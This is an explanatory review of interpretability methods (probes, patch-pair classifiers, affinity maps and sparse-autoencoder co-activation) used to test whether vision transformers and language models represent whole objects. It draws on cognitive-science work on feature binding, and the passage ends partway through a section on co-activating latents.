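# How probing methods establish whether a neural network represents whole objects

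## What it means for a network to represent an object as a whole

Object binding is the representation of which features belong to the same object. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and machine learning researchers now look for it in artificial neural networks, mostly those that process images.

A feature is any property that a network can register, such as red or square. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same features as a scene with a red circle and a blue square. If a network's internal state only listed the features, it would be identical for both scenes, and no later stage of processing could tell them apart.

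To tell the scenes apart, the network needs some further state that changes when the colours swap. It could have a separate unit for every combination, such as one for "red square" and another for "red circle", but ten colours and ten shapes would then require a hundred combination units, compared with twenty feature units. It could also tie each feature to a place, so that red and square both register on the left, or add a common tag to all the features of one object. Engineers do not build any of these solutions into an ordinary network. Training sets the network's internal numbers, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which solution it uses, if any.

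### Where the question comes from

In *Feature binding, attention and object perception* (1998), the psychologist Anne Treisman described the binding problem as how people select and integrate the separate features of objects in the correct combinations. Her best-known answer is feature integration theory, which Treisman and Gelade proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). According to this theory, the visual system registers features early, automatically and in parallel across the whole field of view. It identifies objects only later, in a stage that needs focused attention. Attention goes to one location at a time, and the features at that location combine into one object.

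Treisman and Gelade tested the theory with search times. Six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, in displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. Neither color nor shape alone identifies the target, because every other letter shares one of them. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters. The slope with a target present was 0.43 times the slope without one, close to the half expected if people check letters one by one and stop when they find the target. The estimated rate was about 60 milliseconds per letter. When the same people looked for a blue letter or an S among the same distractors, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on displays that contained a target.

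The theory also predicts that if attention does not reach an object, its features may combine with those of a neighbour, an error Treisman called an illusory conjunction. Treisman and Schmidt reported such errors in 1982. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* describes the finding. Observers who saw a brief, masked flash of blue As and red Bs quite often reported a blue B or a red A, and did so more often than they reported a feature that was absent altogether, such as the green of a green A. They mostly reported the right features but paired them wrongly. It is less certain how much of this is due to attention. A later critique, *Illusory conjunctions*, notes that the 1982 experiment varied attention together with exposure time, spatial uncertainty and how soon people gave their reports.

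Brain damage can make the same errors persistent. A patient known as R.M. had damage to both parietal lobes and a diagnosis of Balint's syndrome, in which people have trouble locating objects and seeing more than one at a time. When shown a yellow square and a blue triangle, he might report a yellow triangle (Treccani, *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, 2018). *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (Robertson, Treisman and colleagues, 1997) reports that he mispaired letters and colours even when he looked directly at one of the letters and had as long as ten seconds to respond.

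Humphreys, in *Feature confirmation in object perception*, later argued for several forms of feature integration where the original theory had one. Treccani describes patients with parietal damage who can still join lines and angles into shapes, even shapes they are not aware of seeing. Pairing a shape with an arbitrary colour, by contrast, seems to depend on attention. In people, assembling an object from its parts and giving it the right colour therefore appear to be partly separate abilities, and there is no reason to assume that a network with one also has the other.

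### Tokens, attention and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, or vectors, and computes new ones. The vector a layer computes for a given piece of the input is called an activation. Most experiments on binding in vision use vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and keep one activation vector, called a patch token, for each patch. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) uses images of 518 by 518 pixels, which yield 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 tokens. Each layer updates every token. Many vision transformers also keep one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which corresponds to no patch and summarizes the whole image.

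Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, which gives a high score when the two vectors are large and point in similar directions, and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the weight aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) and d is the number of entries in each key vector. Each layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. It then processes each token separately.

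A transformer computes the attention weights for all its tokens at once, unlike focused attention in Treisman's theory, which selects one location at a time.

Because information moves between patches only through attention, Li and colleagues argue that any grouping of features into objects must appear as a relation between tokens. They look for a relation they call IsSameObject, which holds when two patches belong to the same object. The argument is strongest for the earliest layers, where a token holds little information beyond its own patch. In deeper layers, a token has already gathered information from elsewhere. The token for one corner of the red square may carry both "red" and "square", and so could the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. Binding might therefore occur within single tokens as well as between them.

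Researchers usually look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. They run images through the network, record the activations at one layer and label each one, for example by whether the patch shows part of a car. The simplest probe multiplies every entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged. If the property concerns two patches, as IsSameObject does, the probe takes two tokens.

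Researchers then score the probe on held-out data (images not used to train it), because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples. A good score on new images means that the layer contains the information in a form this kind of probe can extract.

Accuracy figures are easy to misread, though. In the images Li and colleagues used, most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a rule that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The choice of images matters just as much. Suppose every image with something red and something square contains a red square. A probe for "red square" can then get a perfect score, even on held-out images, by checking for red and for square separately. Detecting this problem requires scenes with the colours swapped, such as a blue square beside a red circle.

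### Four claims under one name

When researchers say that a network represents objects, they may be making any of four claims.

- **Grouping:** the network's activations carry which patches belong to the same object.
- **Assignment:** they carry which features go with which object, so that red goes with the square and blue with the circle.
- **Instance:** they distinguish one particular object from another of the same class, such as this car from the identical car parked next to it.
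- **Use:** the network's later computations, and so its output, depend on this information.

Grouping and assignment need separate evidence, because a network could have either without the other. It might mark all the patches of the left-hand object with one tag and those of the right-hand object with another, while its CLS token receives only the untagged list of red, blue, square and circle. Anything that reads the CLS token would then confuse the two scenes. Conversely, a summary vector could carry "red square, blue circle" even if no signal in the patch tokens traced the outline of either shape.

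The literature does not always distinguish grouping from assignment. Li and colleagues introduce binding as the brain's grouping of colour, shape, motion and other features into a unified representation, but they measure whether two patches belong to the same object. They list among their limitations that they study binding at the level of patches, and they leave more general forms to future work. Their results are direct evidence about grouping, but any conclusion about assignment has to be inferred.

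In many photographs, a network can tell object instances apart by class alone, but this fails when two objects share a class. If an image contains one dog and one chair, a network that registers only "dog" at some patches and "chair" at others has enough information to determine which of those patches belong together. If the image contains two dogs, registering "dog" at a patch doesn't identify which dog the patch belongs to.

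A network can contain information that it never uses. For example, a network trained to name the main animal in a photograph might carry enough information to separate the dog on the left from the dog on the right, but never use it. An ordinary probe cannot detect whether the network uses the information, because it reads the activations without affecting the computation that follows. To test for use, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change an activation and observe what the network then does.

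### Why researchers ask it of networks

The question is partly of practical interest because image generators can attach one object's attributes to another. In an example from Li and colleagues, a dog and a cat both end up wearing sunglasses and a sun-hat.

Some cognitive scientists have also long doubted that feedforward networks, which pass information from input to output without loops, can bind features at all. According to Li and colleagues, critics of vision transformers say that these networks have no mechanism for grouping features flexibly and lack the recurrence, or feedback, needed to refine a representation of an object step by step. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme makes a similar claim about the brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) reports his view that a single forward sweep through the visual areas is enough to categorise features,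 but that grouping, binding and separating a figure from its background require signals from higher areas back to lower ones.

These arguments do not rule out binding in a network without loops. Butlin and colleagues point out that a feedforward network with enough layers can mimic any finite sequence of operations by a network with feedback, provided that its layers repeat the same weights. Ordinary vision transformers do not usually repeat weights, so this shows only that binding does not, in principle, require physical loops. Li and colleagues add that training could favour binding, because information about which patches belong together helps a network to predict. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular trained network binds.

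The question also comes up in the debate about consciousness in AI. Butlin and colleagues listed "indicator properties" drawn from neuroscientific theories of consciousness, on the working hypothesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for being conscious. One indicator, taken from Lamme's theory, is "Input modules generating organised, integrated perceptual representations". They mean representations of coherent scenes, with figures separated from the background and objects in spatial relations to one another. They consider systems with more of the indicators better candidates for consciousness, but don't treat any single indicator as decisive.

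In 2023 they cited evidence that convolutional networks, an older design than the vision transformer, respond more to local shapes and textures than to global shape when trained to classify objects, and tend to ignore the relations between an object's parts. They found systems designed specifically to represent objects more promising. They also warned that a system's architecture, training and behaviour do not always show whether it has an indicator property, so researchers may need to examine the information in its hidden layers. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) includes the indicator in the same words, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) builds on the same approach. The indicator requires more than binding, because a network could group patches correctly without representing how the objects are arranged in space.

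Researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a network represents whole objects. Some think it is enough that a probe can predict from two patch tokens whether they belong to the same object. Others look for features that are active together, much as some neuroscientists have looked for neurons that fire in synchrony, and treat the joint activity as the representation. Others rely on attention maps, and take weights concentrated on the patches of one object as a sign that the network handles those patches as a unit. Researchers with a stricter standard accept only interventions, because they require evidence that the representation affects the network's behaviour. Sceptics hold that networks register features, and perhaps which features usually occur together, without representing whole objects.

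## The case that a readable same-object signal is an object representation

Li and colleagues make the most developed case for treating a successful probe as evidence that a network represents objects. The smallest unit a vision transformer handles is a patch, so they expect any grouping to appear as a relation between patches. On that reasoning, a probe that reliably recovers IsSameObject from two activations is direct evidence of binding.

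This argument works only if the probe is simple. A large enough classifier could use the colours and textures recorded in two activations to compute whether they come from one object, so we would learn little about the network from its success. Li and colleagues therefore look for a signal that a simple operation can recover.

Li and colleagues' best probe computes weighted sums of the entries of each activation and multiplies the sums from one patch by those from the other. A transformer computes attention scores in much the same way, since queries and keys are also weighted sums of activation entries. If the probe can read from two activations that the patches belong together, an attention head in the next layer could in principle read it too. The best reason to call the signal a representation is probably that the information is in a form the network's own operations can read. This does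 not establish that any attention head does read it. They examine that separately, by comparing the signal with attention weights and by scrambling it.

### Five probes and the hypotheses behind them

Let x and y be the activations of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. Every probe maps them to a score between 0 and 1. The score stays the same if x and y are swapped, because whether two patches belong to the same object doesn't depend on their order. In the formulas below, W is the learned weights, b is an adjustable constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

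| Probe | Score | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(Wx + Wy + b), where W is one row of d weights | A weighted sum of the two activations reveals whether the patches belong together |
| Diagonal quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b), where W has non-zero entries only on its diagonal | A few specialised entries of the activation carry the signal |
| Full quadratic | σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b), where W₁ and W₂ have k rows, with k much smaller than d | The signal is spread across many entries |
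| Class-based | pᵀq, where p and q are each patch's probabilities over object classes | The network registers only what kind of object each patch shows |
| Identity-based | pᵀq, where p and q are each patch's probabilities over individual objects | The network first assigns each patch to a particular object, and any comparison comes afterwards |

The diagonal probe multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding entry of y and takes a weighted sum of the products. That would be enough if, for example, entry 7 alone marked which object a patch belonged to.

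The full quadratic probe can also combine different entries. Li and colleagues set W₂ equal to W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, which keeps the score symmetric. The score is then σ(Σᵣ sᵣ(wᵣ·x)(wᵣ·y) + b), where wᵣ is row r of W₁ and sᵣ is −1 for the flipped rows and +1 for the others. Suppose a network marked objects by the sum of entries 3 and 8. The full probe could form the product (x₃ + x₈)(y₃ + y₈), which includes the cross terms x₃y₈ and x₈y₃. The diagonal probe cannot form those terms.

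The class-based probe classifies each patch separately before comparing the two. It converts x into class probabilities p = softmax(Wx + b) and does the same for y. If one patch gets 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for chair, and the other gets 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the second patch instead gets 0.1 for dog and 0.9 for chair, the score falls to 0.18. Patches from two different dogs would also score high, so this probe measures how well class alone predicts whether two patches belong to the same object.

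The identity-based probe uses the same calculation with individual objects in place of classes. Training it is harder because nothing in an image determines which dog is "dog 1" and which is "dog 2". Li and colleagues use a method from object detection, giving the probe 100 interchangeable slots and, for each image, matching slots to the annotated objects in whichever way fits best. The pairwise probes avoid this problem because they don't label individual objects.

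### Why a weighted sum cannot detect sameness

To see what comparing linear and quadratic probes can establish, suppose an image contains two objects and the network codes each patch with a single number, +1 for patches of the left object and −1 for patches of the right one.

| Pair of patches | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the left-hand object | +2 | +1 |
| Both from the right-hand object | −2 | +1 |
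| One from each | 0 | −1 |

A linear probe computes a sum and applies one threshold. Here it would have to accept +2 and −2 but reject the 0 between them, which no single threshold can do. A threshold of 1, for instance, would accept pairs from the left-hand object but wrongly reject pairs from the right-hand one. The product does separate the pairs, since any threshold between −1 and +1 classifies every pair correctly.

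The same problem arises with any numbers. Before the threshold, a linear probe's score is the sum of one number for each patch, g(x) + g(y), apart from a constant. If all patches of object A carry the same code, and likewise for object B, a pair from A scores 2g(A), a pair from B scores 2g(B), and a mixed pair scores g(A) + g(B). The mixed pair's score is always exactly halfway between the other two, so it can never be below both, even if the network tags every object perfectly.

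A linear probe may still do somewhat better than chance on real images by using information about each patch alone, without comparing two patches. For instance, it could learn that a patch of open sky usually belongs to the same stretch of sky as many other patches.

Li and colleagues found that both quadratic probes significantly outperformed the linear one on DINOv2-Large, a large self-supervised vision transformer. They take this to suggest that IsSameObject is a quadratic representation, in keeping with the quadratic form of attention. The example makes that inference look weaker. Its network uses a single number as its code, which a linear probe could read from any one patch, and a product is needed only to compare two patches. Some of the linear probe's failure therefore comes from the comparison itself and would occur with any network.

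Comparing the other probes is more informative, because each can express some form of sameness. The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. Its lead over the diagonal probe suggests that the signal is spread over many entries rather than confined to a few dedicated ones. Li and colleagues conclude from its lead over the class-based probe that the network encodes finer distinctions than class, such as the difference between two cars of the same make and model.

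Li and colleagues attribute the quadratic probe's lead over the identity-based probe to the information lost when a probe forces a continuous activation into discrete identities. For example, a patch that gets 0.5 for each of two objects scores only 0.5 when compared with an identical copy of itself. However, they trained the quadratic probe directly on pairs, whereas they trained the class-based and identity-based probes to label single patches. Some of the quadratic probe's advantage may therefore come from being trained on the task used to score it.

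### Results by model

The images came from ADE20K, a set of photographs with an outline and a class label for each object. Each image has 1,369 patches, which makes more than 936,000 possible pairs, so Li and colleagues drew 64 patches at random from each image and trained the pairwise probes on the pairs among them, about 2,000 per image. A probe that always answered "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs.

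They then compared networks that share the transformer design but learned from different tasks:

- **DINOv2** learns without labels. A "student" network sees one altered view of an image and learns to match the output that a "teacher" network gives for another view.
- **The supervised network** learns to predict the class label of each photograph in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.
- **CLIP** learns to match images with their captions.
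- **MAE** (masked autoencoder) learns to reconstruct the parts of an image that its training procedure has hidden.

Li and colleagues resized the images so that every network divided them into the same patches. The table gives the position of each network's best layer, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the last. The baseline gets 27.4% of pairs wrong, and the table also shows roughly what share of those errors the probe eliminates.

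| Network | Position of best layer | Baseline errors eliminated | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 64% | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 59% | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 54% | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 51% | 86.7% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 42% | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 38% | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 14% | 76.3% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since DINOv2-Small beats the three large networks trained in other ways and DINOv2-Giant does slightly worse than DINOv2-Large.

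Li and colleagues attribute the differences to what each training task rewards. Two altered views of a photograph usually contain the same objects, so DINOv2's training rewards features that stay with an object when the view changes. An ImageNet label names only the dominant object in a photograph, but they argue that learning classes still provides useful information about which object is which. For CLIP, a caption such as "the red car" may act as a pointer that links all the patches of that car.

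The weak result for MAE helps their case in another way. The probe had the same form, the same images and the same labels for every network. If it could work out which patches belong together from whatever colours and textures an activation happens to record, it should have done well on MAE too, because reconstructing an image requires a great deal of such detail. The fact that it did poorly suggests that its success with DINOv2 depends on something that DINOv2 acquired in training. Li and colleagues conclude that binding is an ability networks learn under particular objectives and does not come automatically with the architecture. (MAE might also hold the information in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.)

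The explanations based on training task deserve more caution than the accuracy figures. The abstract on the NeurIPS conference page still gives an earlier ranking, in which binding emerges reliably in DINO, MAE and CLIP and is markedly weaker in supervised networks. The proceedings version ranks the supervised network above MAE. Both versions conclude that binding comes from specific training objectives, but since that conclusion fits either ranking, the details of one ranking give it little support. The networks also learned from different collections of images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

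A later paper, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), partly supports the corrected result for MAE. Singal trained a similar probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, which removes the advantage of always answering "different". He measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-object pair, for which chance is 0.5. On COCO, another collection of annotated photographs, CLIP reached 0.85 and MAE only 0.54. Singal used one layer and one probe for each network, so he may have missed a better layer in MAE.

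*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) found a different order when it used activations to predict whether people would judge two dots to be on the same object. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did best, with 91.9% accuracy. MAE reached 80.7%, below the DINO networks but above the supervised ones. The study used smaller networks than Li and colleagues did, and it read only the last layer of each network rather than the best one. Reading only the last layer may have hurt the supervised networks, since the best layer of the one Li and colleagues tested was less than halfway up. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because the best layer of their MAE network was even earlier. Both studies found that the training task matters and that DINO's tasks produce the strongest signal, but the order of the other networks remains unsettled.

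### Splitting an activation into features and binding

A high score shows that a pair of activations contains information about shared membership. To call this information a representation of objects, Li and colleagues want to identify the part of each activation that carries it. They assume that every activation is the sum of two vectors:

h(x) = f(x) + b(x)

Here h(x) is the activation of patch x at some layer. The feature part, f(x), encodes the patch's attributes, such as texture and shape, in the context of the image. The binding part, b(x), encodes which other patches belong to the same object. Similarly, researchers have found that in language models, an added vector can link a person's name to facts about that person.

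If the assumption holds, there is a way to expose the binding part. Take two identical objects, A and B, in the same image, and choose a patch from the same place on each. The two patches look alike and have nearly the same surroundings, so their feature parts should be almost equal. Subtracting one activation from the other then cancels the features:

h(A) − h(B) = [f(A) − f(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] ≈ b(A) − b(B)

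Li and colleagues prove that the difference can only come from position. A vision transformer starts by adding a vector to each patch to mark its place in the image. Suppose that two identical patches received the same position vector, or none. They would enter the first layer as equal vectors, so the layer would compute the same query, key and value for both. With equal queries and the same set of keys, both patches would have the same attention weights, and so receive the same weighted sum of values. Every other step in the layer applies one fixed rule to each token separately, so the two outputs would also be equal. The same reasoning would apply to every later layer.

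The network cannot tell the two patches apart by their surroundings either. Without position vectors, attention treats the image as an unordered collection of patches, and both patches attend to the same collection.

A transformer's ability to separate identical objects must therefore depend on location. People also rely on location to tell identical things apart, so this alone is no reason to doubt that the transformer represents objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires, as part of its definition of an object, that every object have a distinct set of features, and notes that location often supplies the difference. But the reliance on location makes it hard for a test with identical objects to distinguish a tag for an object from a record of where the object is.

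Identical patches are too rare in ordinary photographs for the subtraction to work, so Li and colleagues use the trained quadratic probe instead. Its matrices W₁ and W₂ project a patch's activation into a small space, and Li and colleagues treat the projections as the patch's binding vectors. They expect the projections to isolate b(x) because photographs contain many objects that differ mainly in their binding part. However, the probe's training rewards any direction that helps predict same-object pairs, which could include directions that encode ordinary features such as colour.

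### The identical-cars test

Li and colleagues used an image with four copies of the same red car, all aligned with the patch grid in the same way. Each patch of car B, C or D therefore had an exact counterpart on car A, whose activation they subtracted from that patch's activation. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most.

The differences formed three clusters, one for each of cars B, C and D, and flat boundaries could separate them using only the first three directions. Li and colleagues conclude that patches of the same car share closely aligned binding vectors, and that the network keeps this information in a small part of its available space. The clusters are their most direct evidence for something like an object tag. Colour and shape could not produce them, and neither could a class label, because all four cars have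 the same class.

Position alone could produce these clusters, though. Every patch of car B is the same distance and direction from its counterpart on car A. If activations recorded position in a code that changed evenly across the image, the subtraction would give nearly the same result for every patch of car B, and another for every patch of car C. Three tidy clusters would appear even if the network did not group patches into cars. The assumed split cannot rule this out, because Li and colleagues explicitly allow the binding part to include any difference in position. A stricter test would have to hold the spacing between patches constant, as *Objects as Addresses* (2026) does for objects of the same category in eight kinds of pretrained vision transformer.

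Li and colleagues also followed the probe's scores through the layers of DINOv2-Large, using an image they made of two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red bodywork or the boat's hull. In the middle layers, it grouped the patches of each individual object. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. They write that binding emerges in the middle layers and is gradually lost in the later ones.

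A simpler image, with two identical cars and a boat, shows the scores in more detail. For two patches of the same object, scores in early layers were around 0.5, which favours neither answer. They moved towards 1 in later layers, although some pairs stayed near 0. For patches from different cars, scores were correctly near 0 before layer 12, but then drifted upwards until many were close to 1 in the final layer, so the layers that got better at joining patches of one car also got worse at separating the two cars.

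The highest overall accuracy, 90.2%, comes from layer 18, well after the two identical cars have begun to merge, so the most accurate layer overall is not the one that best separates individual objects. This is probably because many pairs in ordinary photographs come from objects of different classes, for which grouping by class gives the right answer. Layer 18 still partly distinguishes individuals. On a photograph of overlapping deer, the probe at that layer distinguished one deer from another and joined separate visible regions of the same deer.

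Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position early on to distinguish patches with similar content, and later discards it. DINO's training rewards outputs that stay the same when an object appears elsewhere in the view, so precise location becomes unhelpful in the last layers. To check this, they trained linear probes to recover each patch's coordinates, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. This fits their account of the last few layers, but it fits the earlier drift less well, because the cars started to merge after about layer 12.

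### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Li and colleagues describe the clean split between features and binding as a simplification that needs more empirical work. They also acknowledge in the paper's checklist that they state the split's key conditions informally. This matters because they use the split both to interpret the identical-cars test and to decide what to scramble when they intervene on the network.

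They are similarly careful about claiming that the network uses the signal. Scrambling the supposed binding part made DINOv2 perform worse on its own training objective, but they call this indirect evidence that does not establish a causal link to performance on other tasks. The only other task they tried was segmentation, which means labelling the regions of an image. They did not test whether the signal helps a network count objects or reason about a scene.

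Their claim also covers only grouping, not assignment. Three of the four researchers later worked on *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, where Huang and colleagues treat the grouping of patches as an established ability of vision transformers. They say it was unknown before their own experiments whether such networks also hold information about which features go together.

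## The case from features that are active together

To train a probe for IsSameObject, researchers need images with the objects already outlined. Another approach needs no outlines and instead looks at which of the network's features are active at the same time. On this view, a network represents a car by activating features such as "wheel", "bonnet" and "red" together, and it needs no separate signal to mark them as parts of one object.

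### Cell assemblies, synchrony and firing rates

The idea comes from neuroscience. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when neurons repeatedly fire together, their connections strengthen until they form a "cell assembly". Activity in some of these neurons then tends to set off the rest, so seeing a wheel and a bonnet might activate the whole assembly for a car.

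Assemblies face the binding problem when a scene contains two objects, because two assemblies are active at once and nothing marks which neurons belong to which. Christoph von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 that the brain solves this with timing. A neuron's firing rate would signal how strongly its feature is present, and exactly when it fires would signal which other features it belongs with. For example, the neurons for red and square might fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and those for blue and circle at 12, 37 and 62. All four fire at the same rate, but only neurons for the same object fire in synchrony.

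In 1989 Gray, König, Engel and Singer reported recordings from cat visual cortex that seemed to fit this proposal. Neurons that responded to different parts of the visual field fired rhythmically, at roughly 40 to 60 cycles per second. Their firing was more closely correlated when the patches of light they responded to moved in the same direction than when the patches moved in opposite directions. Things that move together usually belong to one object, so supporters took the synchrony as a sign of binding.

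Shadlen and Movshon objected in *Synchrony Unbound* (1999) that the theory describes how the brain might mark features as bound but not how it works out which features to bind. They also doubted that a cortical neuron, which constantly receives spikes from a great many others, could distinguish meaningful coincidences from accidental ones. Pieter Roelfsema argued in *Solving the binding problem* (2023) that neurons form assemblies by raising their firing rates and don't need to synchronise. On his account, attention to one part of an object raises the activity of the neurons that respond to that part, and the increase spreads along connections between neurons until it covers the whole object. In the example, the neurons for red and square might go from 40 to 60 spikes per second while those for blue and circle stay at 40.

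Both theories in this dispute require more than co-activation. All four neurons are active throughout, and a shared rhythm or a shared increase in firing rate ties red to square. Evidence for either theory is therefore not evidence that co-activation alone is enough to tie features together.

This matters for artificial networks because the usual measures record little more than which features are active. Synchrony has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary transformer, which computes each layer once per image. The counterpart of a raised firing rate could be a more strongly active feature, but researchers who count co-activations usually discard that information by treating every feature above a threshold as "on".

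### Similarity between patches

One way to look for joint activity is to compare the vectors of two patches directly. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) take one kind of vector from the network's last layer, such as the keys, and compute the dot product of one patch's key with every other patch's. They call the result affinity.

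Suppose each entry of the vector stood for one feature. The dot product, Σ xᵣyᵣ, would then grow with every feature active at both patches. Two patches of red bodywork might share "red", "metal" and "car" and score 3, while a patch of bodywork and a patch of grass would share nothing and score 0. Real networks spread features over many entries, but the principle is similar. Because the calculation has no weights to train, it cannot have learned to recognise objects itself, as a probe might.

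To see how well affinity follows objects, Adeli and colleagues picked a patch on an object and checked whether the patches most similar to it lay inside the object's outline. They summarised the results as an AUC, where chance is again 0.5. The table gives their results for the base-size transformers, using queries, and for two convolutional networks. The last column refers to an experiment with people, described below.

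| Network | AUC | Correlation with human reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| MAE | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| DINO (16-pixel patches) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, trained to classify | 0.61 | 0.10 |

MAE's score is surprisingly high, since the probes in the previous section found almost no same-object signal in it. This is probably because affinity increases with any kind of similarity. MAE's training task makes it keep a lot of surface detail, and patches of one object often have similar surfaces. A high AUC therefore shows that patches of the same object tend to have similar vectors, but not why they do.

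In the comparison with people, 72 students viewed photographs from COCO. On each trial, two dots appeared, one at the centre of the image and one about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, and the student pressed a button to say whether they were on the same object. The students were right about 90% of the time. They answered faster when the dots shared an object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, the distance between them did not affect how quickly the students answered. Adeli and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with attention spreading outwards from the central dot and reaching nearby parts of the same object first, as in Roelfsema's account.

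They then built a model of this spreading:

1. Start with the patch under the central dot.
2. Add neighbouring patches whose affinity with the current region is above a threshold.
3. Average the affinity maps of all the patches in the enlarged region, lower the threshold and repeat, for up to 20 steps.

The number of steps the region takes to reach the second dot is the model's prediction of people's reaction time. With DINOv2's vectors, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with average reaction times over 1,020 trials. This was higher than the correlation for the convolutional networks, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ranking. When the dots were on different objects, the model also took longer if they were farther apart, but people did not.

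Some of the model's success may also come from the spreading procedure. Adeli and colleagues note that single affinity maps can be noisy and scattered, and that averaging many of them gives cleaner regions. They also require the region to stay in one piece. Both steps help pick out objects, but the researchers added them to the procedure, and the experiment doesn't show that the network does anything similar.

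### Counting which features occur together

Affinity compares whole vectors and leaves open which features they share. To get at individual features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Here the d's are the directions on the list, each f is how strongly its direction is active, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises errors in the sum and also penalises activity, often by the total of the f's, so most f's are zero for any one input. An entry on the list is called a latent. The separate name is useful because a latent may not match any feature the original network uses.

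Once each latent is either on or off for each input, measuring co-activation is a matter of counting. Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 images and two latents, A and B, with these counts:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| **A on** | 80 | 20 |
| **A off** | 20 | 880 |

Each latent is on in 100 images. If they were independent, both would be on in about 10 images (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000), so 80 is eight times what chance predicts. Two common measures turn the counts into a score:

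- **The Jaccard index** divides the images with both latents on by the images with at least one on: 80 / (80 + 20 + 20) = 0.67.
- **The phi coefficient** is the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no data: (80 × 880 − 20 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 0.78. It is 0 for independent latents.

The choice of measure matters. A simpler measure, the share of images in which A and B are either both on or both off, is 0.96 here. But it would be 0.82 even for two independent latents that are each on in 100 images, because both would be off in most images.

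Both formulas use only the four counts, so neither can distinguish parts of one object from separate objects that often appear together, however many images the researcher adds. Suppose A responds to wheels and B to bonnets, both parts of a car. If A instead responded to forks and B to plates, which are separate objects, the counts could be exactly the same, because people photograph forks with plates about as reliably as they photograph wheels with bonnets.

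Most of the work on co-active latents has used language models, whose input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted latents that were on at the same token in two small models, GPT2-Small and Gemma-2-2b. Most latents were roughly independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that were on together more often than chance predicts. In one cluster, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" were both on for phrases in between, from "many of" to "almost all of", and their relative strength varied with the phrase. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some groups of latents work as units and make most sense as a whole.

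This is about the strongest evidence for the view in this literature, and it concerns shades of meaning rather than objects. In other clusters, latents were active together because the text was ambiguous. For example, latents for two senses of "how" (as in "how are you?" and "how tough this is") were both active when either sense was possible. These latents represent competing readings, so it would be a mistake to treat all latents that are active together as parts of one thing.

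*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used the whole set of active latents as its unit of analysis. In clustering experiments on ordinary text, it found preliminary evidence that such sets are meaningful. But when it changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the set of latents did not change in a way that matched how people would understand the difference. If a set of latents worked like a list of parts, swapping one part should mostly have swapped the latents for that part.

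### Other causes of co-activation

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the features share a scene. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two latents of Gemma-2-2b as occurring together if both were active in the same block of 256 tokens. Across 50,000 documents, the latents fell into large groups that corresponded to types of document. When they were divided into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A block of 256 tokens is more like a whole photograph than a patch of one, and its latents share a setting.

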